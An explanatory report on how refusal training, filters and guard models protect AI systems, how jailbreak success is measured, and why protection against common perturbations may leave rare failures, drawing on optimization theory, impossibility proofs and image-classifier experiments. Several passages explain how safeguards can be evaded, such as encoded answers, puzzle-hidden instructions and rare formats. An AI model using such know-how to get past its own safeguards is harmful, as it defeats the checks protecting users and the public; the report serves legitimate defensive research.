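# Robustness trade-offs in refusal training, filters and guardrails for AI models

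## What refusal training, filters and guardrails do, and what robustness means for them

Safeguards are the measures developers use to try to stop AI models from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines harmful requests. A filter is a separate classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that checks the user's prompts, the model's answers or both, and blocks what it scores as harmful. Many filters are themselves language models, which engineers call guard models. "Guardrail" can mean a filter, refusal training, or a system that combines the two.

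Real requests can be misspelt, reworded or cut off, and attackers word some of them carefully to get past safeguards. A safeguard that works only on the textbook form of a harmful request is of little use, so developers also train and test safeguards on altered requests. They do this to make everyday failures rarer, but it is much harder to find out whether it also causes rare, severe failures elsewhere.

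### One request through a deployed system

When someone asks a commercial chatbot how to produce a toxin, the request first reaches an input filter, which labels it safe or unsafe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines such a filter as a function $g_{\text{in}}: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible queries, 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe. The label is usually based on a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the system blocks a request. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

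*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents an input filter built from a language model. The system puts the whole prompt into a template that describes the classification task, then uses the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the filter predicts as the label. If the label is "harmful", the system blocks the request.

If the request passes, the model receives it. The model generates its response one token at a time, and refusal training makes a refusal the likely response to certain kinds of request, rather than adding a separate yes-or-no step. A model can also answer the harmless part of a question and leave out the rest. The refusal boundary can vary between accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a stricter boundary that OpenAI trained into the model and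 can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

The output filter runs last. It checks the answer, sometimes together with the prompt, and blocks or allows it. Sharma and colleagues' output filter scores the answer without the prompt while the model is still writing, so it can cut the answer off partway. Their input filter also blocks prompts that ask for an answer in a private code, because such an answer would look harmless without the prompt.

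In OpenAI's system around GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then decides which responses to block. For higher-risk uses, additional classifiers check the numbers that GPT-6 Astra computes internally as it writes. OpenAI may also review, restrict or close an account that keeps triggering the monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the wider scheme as model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

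The case for several layers is partly arithmetic. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the input filter misses the request ($I$), the model complies ($M$) and the output filter misses the answer ($O$), so

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(I)\cdot P(M \mid I)\cdot P(O \mid I, M).$$

If three layers each fail on one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, one request in a thousand gets through. If they all fail on the same requests, for example because the same odd phrasing defeats all three, one in ten gets through and the extra layers add no protection. OpenAI gives this as its reason for training the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers. A harmless request is rejected if any one layer rejects it, so three layers that each reject 1% of harmless requests will together reject between 1% and 3%, depending on how much the rejections overlap.

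Anyone claiming robustness has to specify whether they mean the model or the whole system. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights (the numbers that training sets), but only Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without the production filters, so they measure only refusal training. Testing the same model with the filters on and off can also show which layer is providing the protection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) used this comparison to trace a gap to an early version's refusals, for which the production filters compensated.

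### Average-case and worst-case robustness

A common perturbation is a change that ordinary use produces, such as a typo, a paraphrase or random noise. An adversarial input is one that somebody searched for or designed to make a safeguard fail. The same text can be either, depending on how it came about. For example, a typo is a common perturbation if a hurried user makes it, but an adversarial input if someone picked it after a thousand trials because it gets past the filter.

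Let $f(x) = 1$ if the system gives harmful output on input $x$, and $f(x) = 0$ if it does not. Average-case robustness concerns the failure rate over a stated distribution of inputs $D$:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x)] = \sum_{x} D(x)\, f(x).$$

Worst-case robustness concerns whether any input at all in an allowed set $A$ causes a failure:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A} f(x).$$

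Lower values are better in both formulas. (Most models choose their words partly at random, so $f(x)$ is strictly a probability, and the second formula picks out the input with the highest $f(x)$.) Neither number means much until $D$ or $A$ is specified. For example, a failure rate for English typos does not predict the rate for Turkish typos, and a guarantee that covers two changed letters does not cover a rewritten sentence.

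She and colleagues use both notions in one definition for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's query before the model answers. They call an input filter robust if $g_{\text{in}}(x) = g_{\text{in}}(x_{\text{RAG}})$ for every query $x$, where $x_{\text{RAG}}$ is the query with harmless documents attached. This is a worst-case requirement, since a single counterexample violates it. But they measure an average, the flip rate, which is the share of queries in a dataset on which the label changes. The definition also requires only that labels be consistent, not correct, so a filter that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero. They therefore count separately the flips that turn a right label into a wrong one.

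The two notions can diverge widely, as in this invented example. A filter has to catch harmful requests on one subject, which come in three forms. The developer later retrains the filter on misspelt examples.

| Form of the request | Share of harmful requests | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Misspelt | 9.99% | 20% | 1% |
| Rare format | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

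Retraining reduces the average failure rate from about 2.0% to about 0.11%, roughly an eighteenfold improvement, but the worst case, $R_{\text{worst}}$, is still 1. The filter works much better for ordinary users but gives no added protection against an attacker who knows about the rare format, because an attacker does not draw requests at random from $D$.

The retraining removed most ordinary failures but left an old weakness to the rare format, so that format's share of misses rose from one in 200 to about one in eleven. Someone who studied only the remaining failures could easily conclude that the retraining had created a new weakness.

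### What the usual metrics count

Attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ greatly on the same data. If 100 harmful requests get ten attempts each and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the first rate is 5%. The second is 50% if the successes fall on 50 different requests, and 5% if they all fall on the same five. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, at least one of $k$ attempts at a request would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, but real requests differ in difficulty and real attackers learn from failed attempts.

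OpenAI reports a strict variant of the second version, called the worst-case defender success rate, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. This covers only the attempts that were made, and the worst case over all allowed inputs is at least as bad. A finite search can therefore prove that a failure exists, but not that none does. Estimating how much a long run of clean tests does establish requires the statistics of rare events. The result also depends on who is searching. An adaptive attack, designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test, is a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks.

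A false refusal occurs when a harmless request is blocked or declined, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests this happens to. An attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate, because no attack would succeed against a system that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a public safety index in December, gives this reason for combining the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index's comparisons mix models with systems, however, because the company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs openly downloadable models locally without safety classifiers.

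A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that defeats a safeguard on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues add that the answers must be detailed and specific. In symbols, with $m$ for a method that turns a request $q$ into an input $m(q)$, and $Q$ for the harmful requests of the domain,

$$\exists\, m:\quad \Pr_{q \sim Q}\,[\,f(m(q)) = 1\,] \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small. The order matters: the method comes first and has to work for nearly all the requests. A system might fail on every single request in $Q$ and still have no universal jailbreak, if each request needed an attack of its own.

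Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because these could help a non-expert carry out a complex scientific process. Such a person needs answers to many questions and cannot check them, so one leaked answer is seldom enough. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology and chemistry, but in cybersecurity it also tracks narrow failures that enable one consequential step of a severe attack. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that grades a jailbreak's scope from zero to three. A jailbreak graded zero works on a single action or target, while one graded three carries over without redesign to unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

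Developers do not claim strict worst-case robustness. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of the current type, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents the successor to Anthropic's earlier filters, states that no defence is perfectly robust. If $R_{\text{worst}}$ is 1 for every system in use, it cannot rank them. In practice, it is more useful to measure how many attempts or hours an attacker needs and how much harm a successful attack would do.

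### Moved, hidden and leftover failures

A rare severe failure in a system that has had robustness training is weak evidence that robustness to common perturbations creates such failures, because the failure could have come about in at least three different ways.

A moved failure is one that the robustness work made more likely or worse while reducing failures elsewhere. It is the only one of the three for which the answer to the question is yes. A hidden failure is one that the work removed from ordinary tests but that still appears under some special condition, such as a particular cue in the prompt. The harmful behaviour is no more common than before, but the developer can no longer detect it with ordinary tests. A leftover failure existed before the work and was unaffected by it, like the rare format in the table above.

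To tell them apart, one has to follow the same harmful request through the versions before and after the work, once in plain form and once under the special condition. In their clearest form the patterns look like this:

| | Plain form, before → after | Special condition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | answered → refused | refused → answered |
| Hidden | answered → refused | answered → answered |
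| Leftover | refused → refused | answered → answered |

(For a moved failure, the improvement may also show up on other requests.) In the "after" state of all three rows, the system refuses the plain request and answers it under the special condition, so no amount of testing on the finished system alone will distinguish the three cases.

Average failure rates do not help much either. If the old filter in the invented example had missed only 5% of requests in the rare format, and the new one missed all of them, retraining would have done real damage. The average would still fall from 2.0% to 0.11%, because the rare format has a weight of only one in ten thousand. Testers therefore have to measure failures in the rare condition directly. They also have to grade how harmful each answer is, since failures can become more harmful without becoming more frequent.

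Comparing a model before and after robustness training can mislead, because successive versions of a commercial model also differ in many other ways. The cleanest test is to train two copies from the same starting point, one with the robustness training and one without. The choice of attacks also matters. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from attacker models that it instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so, as the company points out, those earlier models are expected to score lower. Such a set is well suited to checking whether known weaknesses have been fixed, but not to finding new ones. Finding those requires searching for attacks against the new version and then replaying them on the old one.

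If an attack found on the retrained model fails on the old version, the old version may still have the same weakness, because the attack may be fitted too closely to the new one. Checking this requires a fresh search for attacks on the old version, with the same effort. If that search finds an equally severe failure under the same condition, the retraining did not create the weakness. If repeated searches find nothing, there is much stronger evidence that retraining moved the failure.

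## Why protection against expected disturbances can leave a system exposed to rare ones

Research on forest fires, power grids and the internet gives a general reason to expect that carefully tuning a system against common disturbances will shift its failures to rare disturbances. The argument depends on the assumption that all protection draws on the same fixed supply of resources.

### Highly optimized tolerance

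Carlson and Doyle introduced the idea in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* at the end of the 1990s, using a model forest on a square grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands more often in some regions than in others, and burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The forester wants as many trees as possible to survive on average, and can leave cells empty as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle added trees to a 32-by-32 grid one at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected number of surviving trees. At the best density, more than 90% of the cells still held a tree after the fire, on average.

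The firebreaks ended up mostly where sparks are common, and cut that part of the forest into small patches. Regions where sparks seldom land had few firebreaks and large patches, so a spark there starts a big fire. Carlson and Doyle call this highly optimized tolerance. Such a system copes well with the hazards its designer planned for but is very sensitive to other hazards and to flaws in the design. For example, a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. They stress that the model does not realistically represent any specific system.

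Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, derive the result without a map. Suppose disturbance $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and causes a loss $l_i$, which shrinks as the designer spends more protection $r_i$ on it. In a slightly simplified form, $l_i = r_i^{-b}$, where $b > 0$ describes how quickly protection pays off. The problem is then to minimise

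$$\sum_i p_i\, l_i = \sum_i p_i\, r_i^{-b} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i = R,$$

where $R$ is the total protection available. At the optimum, shifting a little protection from one disturbance to another cannot reduce the expected loss, so the last unit must save the same amount everywhere:

$$b\, p_i\, r_i^{-(b+1)} = \lambda \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Solving for $r_i$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the protection adds up to $R$, gives

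$$r_i = R\,\frac{p_i^{1/(1+b)}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/(1+b)}}, \qquad l_i \propto p_i^{-b/(1+b)}.$$

Rarer disturbances get less protection and cause larger losses. When $b = 1$, a disturbance that is a hundred times rarer than another gets a tenth of the protection and causes ten times the loss.

With $b = 1$, $R = 1$ and two disturbances with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, equal protection gives each disturbance $r = 0.5$ and a loss of 2, so the expected loss is also 2. The optimal shares are proportional to $\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$ and $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, which makes them about 0.909 and 0.091. The frequent disturbance then causes a loss of 1.10 and the rare one a loss of 10.95, so the expected loss is $0.99 \times 1.10 + 0.01 \times 10.95 \approx 1.20$. Switching from equal to optimal protection cuts the expected loss by 40% but makes the loss from the rare disturbance more than five times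 as large.

This is a moved failure in the full sense. A designer who knows the probabilities and cares only about the average loss should still choose this design, as long as the probabilities don't change. If the rare disturbance occurred about 9% of the time instead of 1%, equal protection would do just as well, and above 9% it would do better. An attacker who can pick the rare disturbance every time causes a loss of 11, compared with 2 under equal protection. Carlson and Doyle's forest has the same weakness. They designed it for sparks concentrated in one region, and when they then let sparks fall evenly, larger fires became more common than smaller ones.

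*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) raises the main objection to the theory, which is that the very large fires depend on the designer being indifferent between one loss of 100 trees and 100 losses of one tree. Newman and colleagues gave the forester an aversion to large losses and optimised the forest again on a 128-by-128 grid. The average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with a moderate aversion and to 0.888 with a strong one, while the chance of losing nearly everything dropped towards zero. They add that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

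The same remedy works in the two-disturbance example. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) gives a general version in which the designer minimises the average of $l_i^{\gamma}$, which makes $r_i$ proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\gamma b)}$. Setting $\gamma = 2$ gives large losses much more weight and reduces the rare event's loss from 10.95 to 5.63, while the expected loss rises only from 1.20 to 1.26. A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between common and rare disturbances, but rare failures are severe only if the designer also gives severity no extra weight. A developer who puts more effort into requests about weapons than their frequency would justify is already giving severity extra weight.

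### A trade-off that is a theorem

Control engineering has a proven trade-off of a similar kind. A feedback controller, such as a car's cruise control, measures how far a system has drifted from its target and pushes it back. Disturbances can be slow, like a long hill, or fast, like gusts of wind, and engineers describe their speed by a frequency $\omega$. Let $|S(i\omega)|$ be the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at that frequency. Below 1 the controller suppresses the disturbance, and above 1 it amplifies it. Bode's sensitivity integral, under the standard conditions, is

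$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(i\omega)|\, d\omega = 0.$$

If the controller suppresses disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

This result requires a linear system whose behaviour does not change over time and that is stable both with and without feedback. Its response must also fall off at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive and the trade-off is harsher. If the response falls off only as $1/\omega$, the integral can be negative, and feedback can then suppress more than it amplifies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, trace the constraint to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

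Even where the integral is exactly zero, the amplification need not be severe. Suppose a controller reduces disturbances to a fraction $\rho$ of their size at all frequencies up to $\omega_c$, and the amplification has to fit between $\omega_c$ and $\omega_l$. The largest amplification $s_{\max}$ then satisfies

$$\ln s_{\max} \ge \frac{\omega_c \ln(1/\rho)}{\omega_l - \omega_c}.$$

For a tenfold reduction, the peak is at least 10 if the second range is as wide as the first, but it can be as low as 1.26 if the second range is ten times as wide. *Sensitivity integrals and related inequalities for process control systems* (2019) shows that the lower limit on the peak's logarithm shrinks to zero as the available range grows without bound. A severe peak therefore requires both a conserved total and a narrow range to spread it over.

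Bode's theorem shows that a waterbed effect can be exact in a linear feedback loop. A text filter is not such a loop, and requests have no frequencies to integrate over, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a filter's errors add up to a constant.

### What the fixed budget would be in an AI safeguard

To apply highly optimized tolerance to a safeguard, let $l_i$ be the harm it lets through on requests of form $i$, and $r_i$ the amount of some resource the developer devotes to that form. The argument applies only if the resource is limited, so that using more of it on one form leaves less for another. Four possible resources fit this description to different degrees.

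A small filter has a limited number of weights for separating harmful from harmless text, so training it on misspellings could overwrite something it had learned about rare formats. The developer can use a larger filter to ease this limit. Compute is also limited because the filter has to read every request quickly, but a system can use more compute on some requests than on others, as OpenAI's does with its fast classifier and slower model.

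Customers will tolerate only so many false refusals, so that limit is the closest thing to a real budget, although a better filter can block more attacks without causing more false refusals. Training examples compete with each other only if the developer fixes their number or the length of training. A developer who adds 10,000 misspelt examples can usually keep all the old ones and train for longer.

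The two-disturbance example shows how much depends on this:

| Design | Total protection | Loss, frequent | Loss, rare | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lowest expected loss | 1 | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 |
| Equal protection, plus 0.41 for the frequent disturbance | 1.41 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| One defence that works fully against both | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

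If the developer adds protection against the frequent disturbance without reducing protection against the rare one, the rare loss stays at 2 and is a leftover failure. A larger budget doesn't guarantee that the rare loss will stay at 2. A developer who redistributes the whole budget to minimize expected loss would need about 5.5 times the original total to bring the rare loss back down to 2.

There is no trade-off when one defence works against both expected and rare disturbances, because the average and the worst case improve together. A filter that recognises a request for a toxin by its meaning may catch it when it is misspelt, reworded or in some unusual formats, while a filter that has only memorised common misspellings will miss the reworded and unusually formatted versions. How much protection carries over from one form of request to another has to be tested by experiment and can differ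 between filters.

The rare loss of 10.95 is worse only in comparison with equal protection. If the system started with almost no protection against the rare disturbance, the optimised design improves its protection against that disturbance too. The formula also lets losses grow without limit as protection approaches zero, whereas a safeguard can fail on at most 100% of requests.

A fixed-budget explanation can at least be tested by experiment. If capacity is the limit, performance on rare forms should fall further as training concentrates on common ones, and fall less in a larger filter trained the same way. If it falls just as much in a filter ten times the size, the loss needs another explanation, such as the geometric argument about excessive invariance, which involves no budget.

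Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that treating robustness as a fixed property "inadvertently promotes brittleness". They point out that jailbreaks often appear within days of a guardrail update, but failures that the update did not fix would produce the same pattern. Their formal argument concerns an agent that plans with a distorted picture of probabilities and rewards. In any environment with at least three states and two steps, some distortion leads the agent to a catastrophic choice, but the proof does not involve robustness training. They also suggest that a robustness certificate can make developers overconfident. This is plausible, and overconfidence would make the system more dangerous to rely on, but it would not weaken the safeguard itself.

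### Proofs that filters must fail

Several researchers have tried to prove that no filter or set of guardrails can be perfect. Their arguments apply to every filter of a certain kind, including those with no robustness training, so they cannot show that such training causes filters to fail.

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No filter can therefore correctly classify every program that a model might read or write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory.

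Their second theorem covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible scrambling the user asks for, that the user can undo it, that the filter has no information about which scrambling the user chose, and that a scrambled harmful answer still counts as harmful. If some texts are permissible and others are not, then for any permissible text $x$, some reversible scrambling turns a harmful text $y$ into $x$. The filter would have to block $x$ because it might be a scrambled $y$, so the only consistent policies are to block everything or nothing.

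A filter that reads only the answer may be in this position if the model is good enough at following instructions. But a system can also block the request to scramble the answer, as Anthropic's input filter does with requests for private codes. Glukhov and colleagues point out that judging the instructions in a prompt leads back to Rice's theorem, which rules out a filter that is right about every set of instructions. A filter could still refuse any instructions it cannot analyse.

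*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) distinguishes between a sound guardrail, which blocks everything dangerous, and a complete one, which blocks only what is dangerous. No algorithm can be both for a non-trivial kind of program behaviour, but it can be one of them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that a guard is sound if it blocks every output, and that a less drastic guard could allow only a subset of outputs that it has verified. Under the theorem's assumptions, however, every sound guard falsely refuses infinitely many permitted outputs. The proven trade-off is therefore between missed harm and false refusals, not between common and rare attacks. If output length is capped, a guard that is both sound and complete exists in principle, even if only as an impossibly large lookup table.

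In cryptography, a time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computation. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, if such puzzles exist, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from innocent ones. The harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

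The theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that filters fail for every model. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they note that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. They also assume that the filter lacks full access to the model's internals. Classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, like those around GPT-6 Astra, do not fit that assumption.

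For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that any model has a harmful counterpart whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof relies on an abstract judge of harm that nobody can consult. This assumption suits answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. They say that building an output filter is trivial if harm is easy to recognise.

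The broadest claim comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy has since published his proof. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (June 2026), the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them.

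Vassilev adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He considers a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and has a valid proof. The argument uses statements of the form "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$", where $x$ is a prompt that the policy blocks and $n$ is a whole number. Only finitely many programs have length $n$ or less, but the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because one can always pad a bad prompt with harmless text. So for each $n$, the statement is true for infinitely many $x$.

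We can write a program that searches through all these prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, then outputs the $x$ in question. Storing $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for large $n$ this program is shorter than $n$. A program this short that outputs $x$ would contradict the accepted statement. The checker can therefore never accept any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

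In Vassilev's proof, the checker cannot prove a certain fact about the length of programs. Whether a prompt is harmful is a separate matter, and Vassilev defines the prompts in the proof as ones that the policy blocks. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length, and a filter that blocks everything lets no harmful prompt through. So the theorem does not establish that every set of guardrails must let some harmful prompt through. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap, and in one of its two cases the statement to be proved is false, so the checker should not accept it.

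His argument from the ambiguity of language is more persuasive in practice, because people can express the same intent in far more ways than a finite set of rules is likely to anticipate. He recommends that red teams (people who attack a system to test it) search constantly for new adversarial prompts, and that developers update guardrails against each one and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This advice would not work if updates regularly introduced weaknesses as serious as those they fixed.

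Adding a rule to a blocklist never unblocks a prompt, so any harmful prompt that still gets through would also have got through before. Help Net Security's summary of Gödel, in which adding statements to resolve contradictions produces new ones, might suggest that new rules create new holes. But adding an axiom to a formal system never makes a provable statement unprovable, so anything the enlarged system can't prove was already unprovable. Retraining a classifier, however, can cause new failures because it changes the weights that produced its earlier correct decisions.

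## Trade-offs measured in image classifiers

Researchers first measured this kind of damage cleanly in image classifiers, mostly between 2019 and 2022. Images suit this work because software can add exact amounts of fog or noise to a photograph without changing what it shows, and because matched classifiers take little compute to train. The experiments found that failures did move from one kind of input to another, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how the researchers trained the classifier.

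### Adversarial training

The simplest robustness training is noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images. Adversarial training adds the change that hurts the classifier most. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write its objective as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ is a training image with correct label $y_i$, and the loss $\ell$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes. A typical choice is $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon$ is often 8/255, about 3% of the brightness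 range.

The inner step (the max) is an attack on the current classifier. The fast gradient sign method does it in one move, by shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

This would be the worst permitted change if the loss were linear in the pixels, which it isn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the direction each time, and clips any pixel change larger than $\varepsilon$. It finds changes that raise the loss more, but training with $N$ steps typically takes $N$ times as long as ordinary training.

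The outer step (the min) adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, treating those images as fixed even though the worst-case change depends on the weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem, under which moving the weights against the loss gradient at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in the experiments.

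### Fog and contrast

There was a good reason to expect robustness to random noise and robustness to attacks to improve together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered a classifier whose decision boundary is a flat plane. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes it err at rate $\mu$, the nearest misclassified image lies at distance

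$$d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ typically moves it a distance of 5.54. If 1% of such noisy images cause errors, there is an error only 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer than the noisy images themselves. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested came fairly close to this relationship, and both noise augmentation and adversarial training made them more robust to noise and to attacks.

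Both methods also made the classifiers much less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained the pattern by frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves carry fine texture. Natural photographs are mostly low-frequency. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than a photograph, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies. A classifier can become robust to noise by ignoring fine detail, but it then relies more on the low-frequency content that fog and contrast changes disturb.

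To test this, Yin and colleagues added single waves of a fixed strength to test images and recorded the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary classifier was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. In a separate test with random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as the classifiers trained with either method.

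They also put a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, in front of a classifier and trained it with no added noise at all. It showed the same trade-off, which is good evidence that the loss of fine detail is at least part of the cause. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity:

| Training | Unaltered images | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | All 15 perturbations |
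|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 68 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
| Noise augmentation | 94 | 92 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| Low-pass filter | 92 | 74 | 82 | 69 | 83 |
| AutoAugment (a varied mixture of image changes) | 97 | 78 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised average relative error. Yin and colleagues calculated relative error by dividing each classifier's error on each perturbation by the ordinary classifier's error, then averaging the ratios. The average was 8% higher with adversarial training than with ordinary training, partly because error on brightness changes more than doubled, from about 5% to 13%.

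The training reduced some everyday failures but caused more failures under fog and poor contrast, which are also common perturbations.

One experiment also contradicts the frequency account. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have made it better at handling fog. Its accuracy on the heaviest fog instead fell from 74% to 46%, even though it became more robust to low-frequency waves. They suggest that a classifier can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs.

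A year later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues showed in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) that noise augmentation need not do this damage. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it further with noise on half of the images in each batch, after tuning the noise strength. Average accuracy on 15 perturbations rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. The average without the noise perturbations, which resemble the training images, rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy fell only from 46% to 44% on fog and by 0.2 points on unaltered images, and it stayed at 39% on contrast.

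This contradicted Geirhos and colleagues (2018) and Lopes and colleagues (2019), who had found that training on noise does not carry over to other perturbations, and Ford and colleagues, who had found only a weak benefit. Rusak and colleagues point to differences in method. Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise, while Ford and colleagues trained a different network from scratch and added noise to every image. The versions of the test images also differed, which can greatly affect accuracy. One of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained networks was 57% accurate on images with the most severe Gaussian noise added directly in software, but only 10% accurate on the published copies, which JPEG compression had altered almost imperceptibly.

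Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training was associated with lower accuracy on perturbed images. In one large ImageNet network, accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on contrast. That network also had an extra denoising layer, but a smaller adversarially trained network showed drops of similar size. Overall, both networks lost about ten points across the 15 perturbations. Ford and colleagues had earlier reported gains on CIFAR-10, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) had reported them on a reduced version of ImageNet, though with a variant of adversarial training that later turned out not to protect against attacks.

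Training with noise even made networks slightly harder to attack, so the damage was an avoidable side effect of making them robust. The damage depended on the training method, including small details such as how many images in a batch stay clean.

### Excessive invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, identified a trade-off that tuning cannot remove. Robustness training tells the classifier to give the same answer everywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image $x$. Suppose another image $x'$ lies within that distance but has a different correct label. Then robustness at $x$ requires

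$$f(x') = f(x), \quad \text{while the correct labels differ,}$$

so the classifier must get at least one of the two wrong. This is excessive invariance, where a classifier ignores a change that does alter the correct answer. Neither a larger network nor more training data would help.

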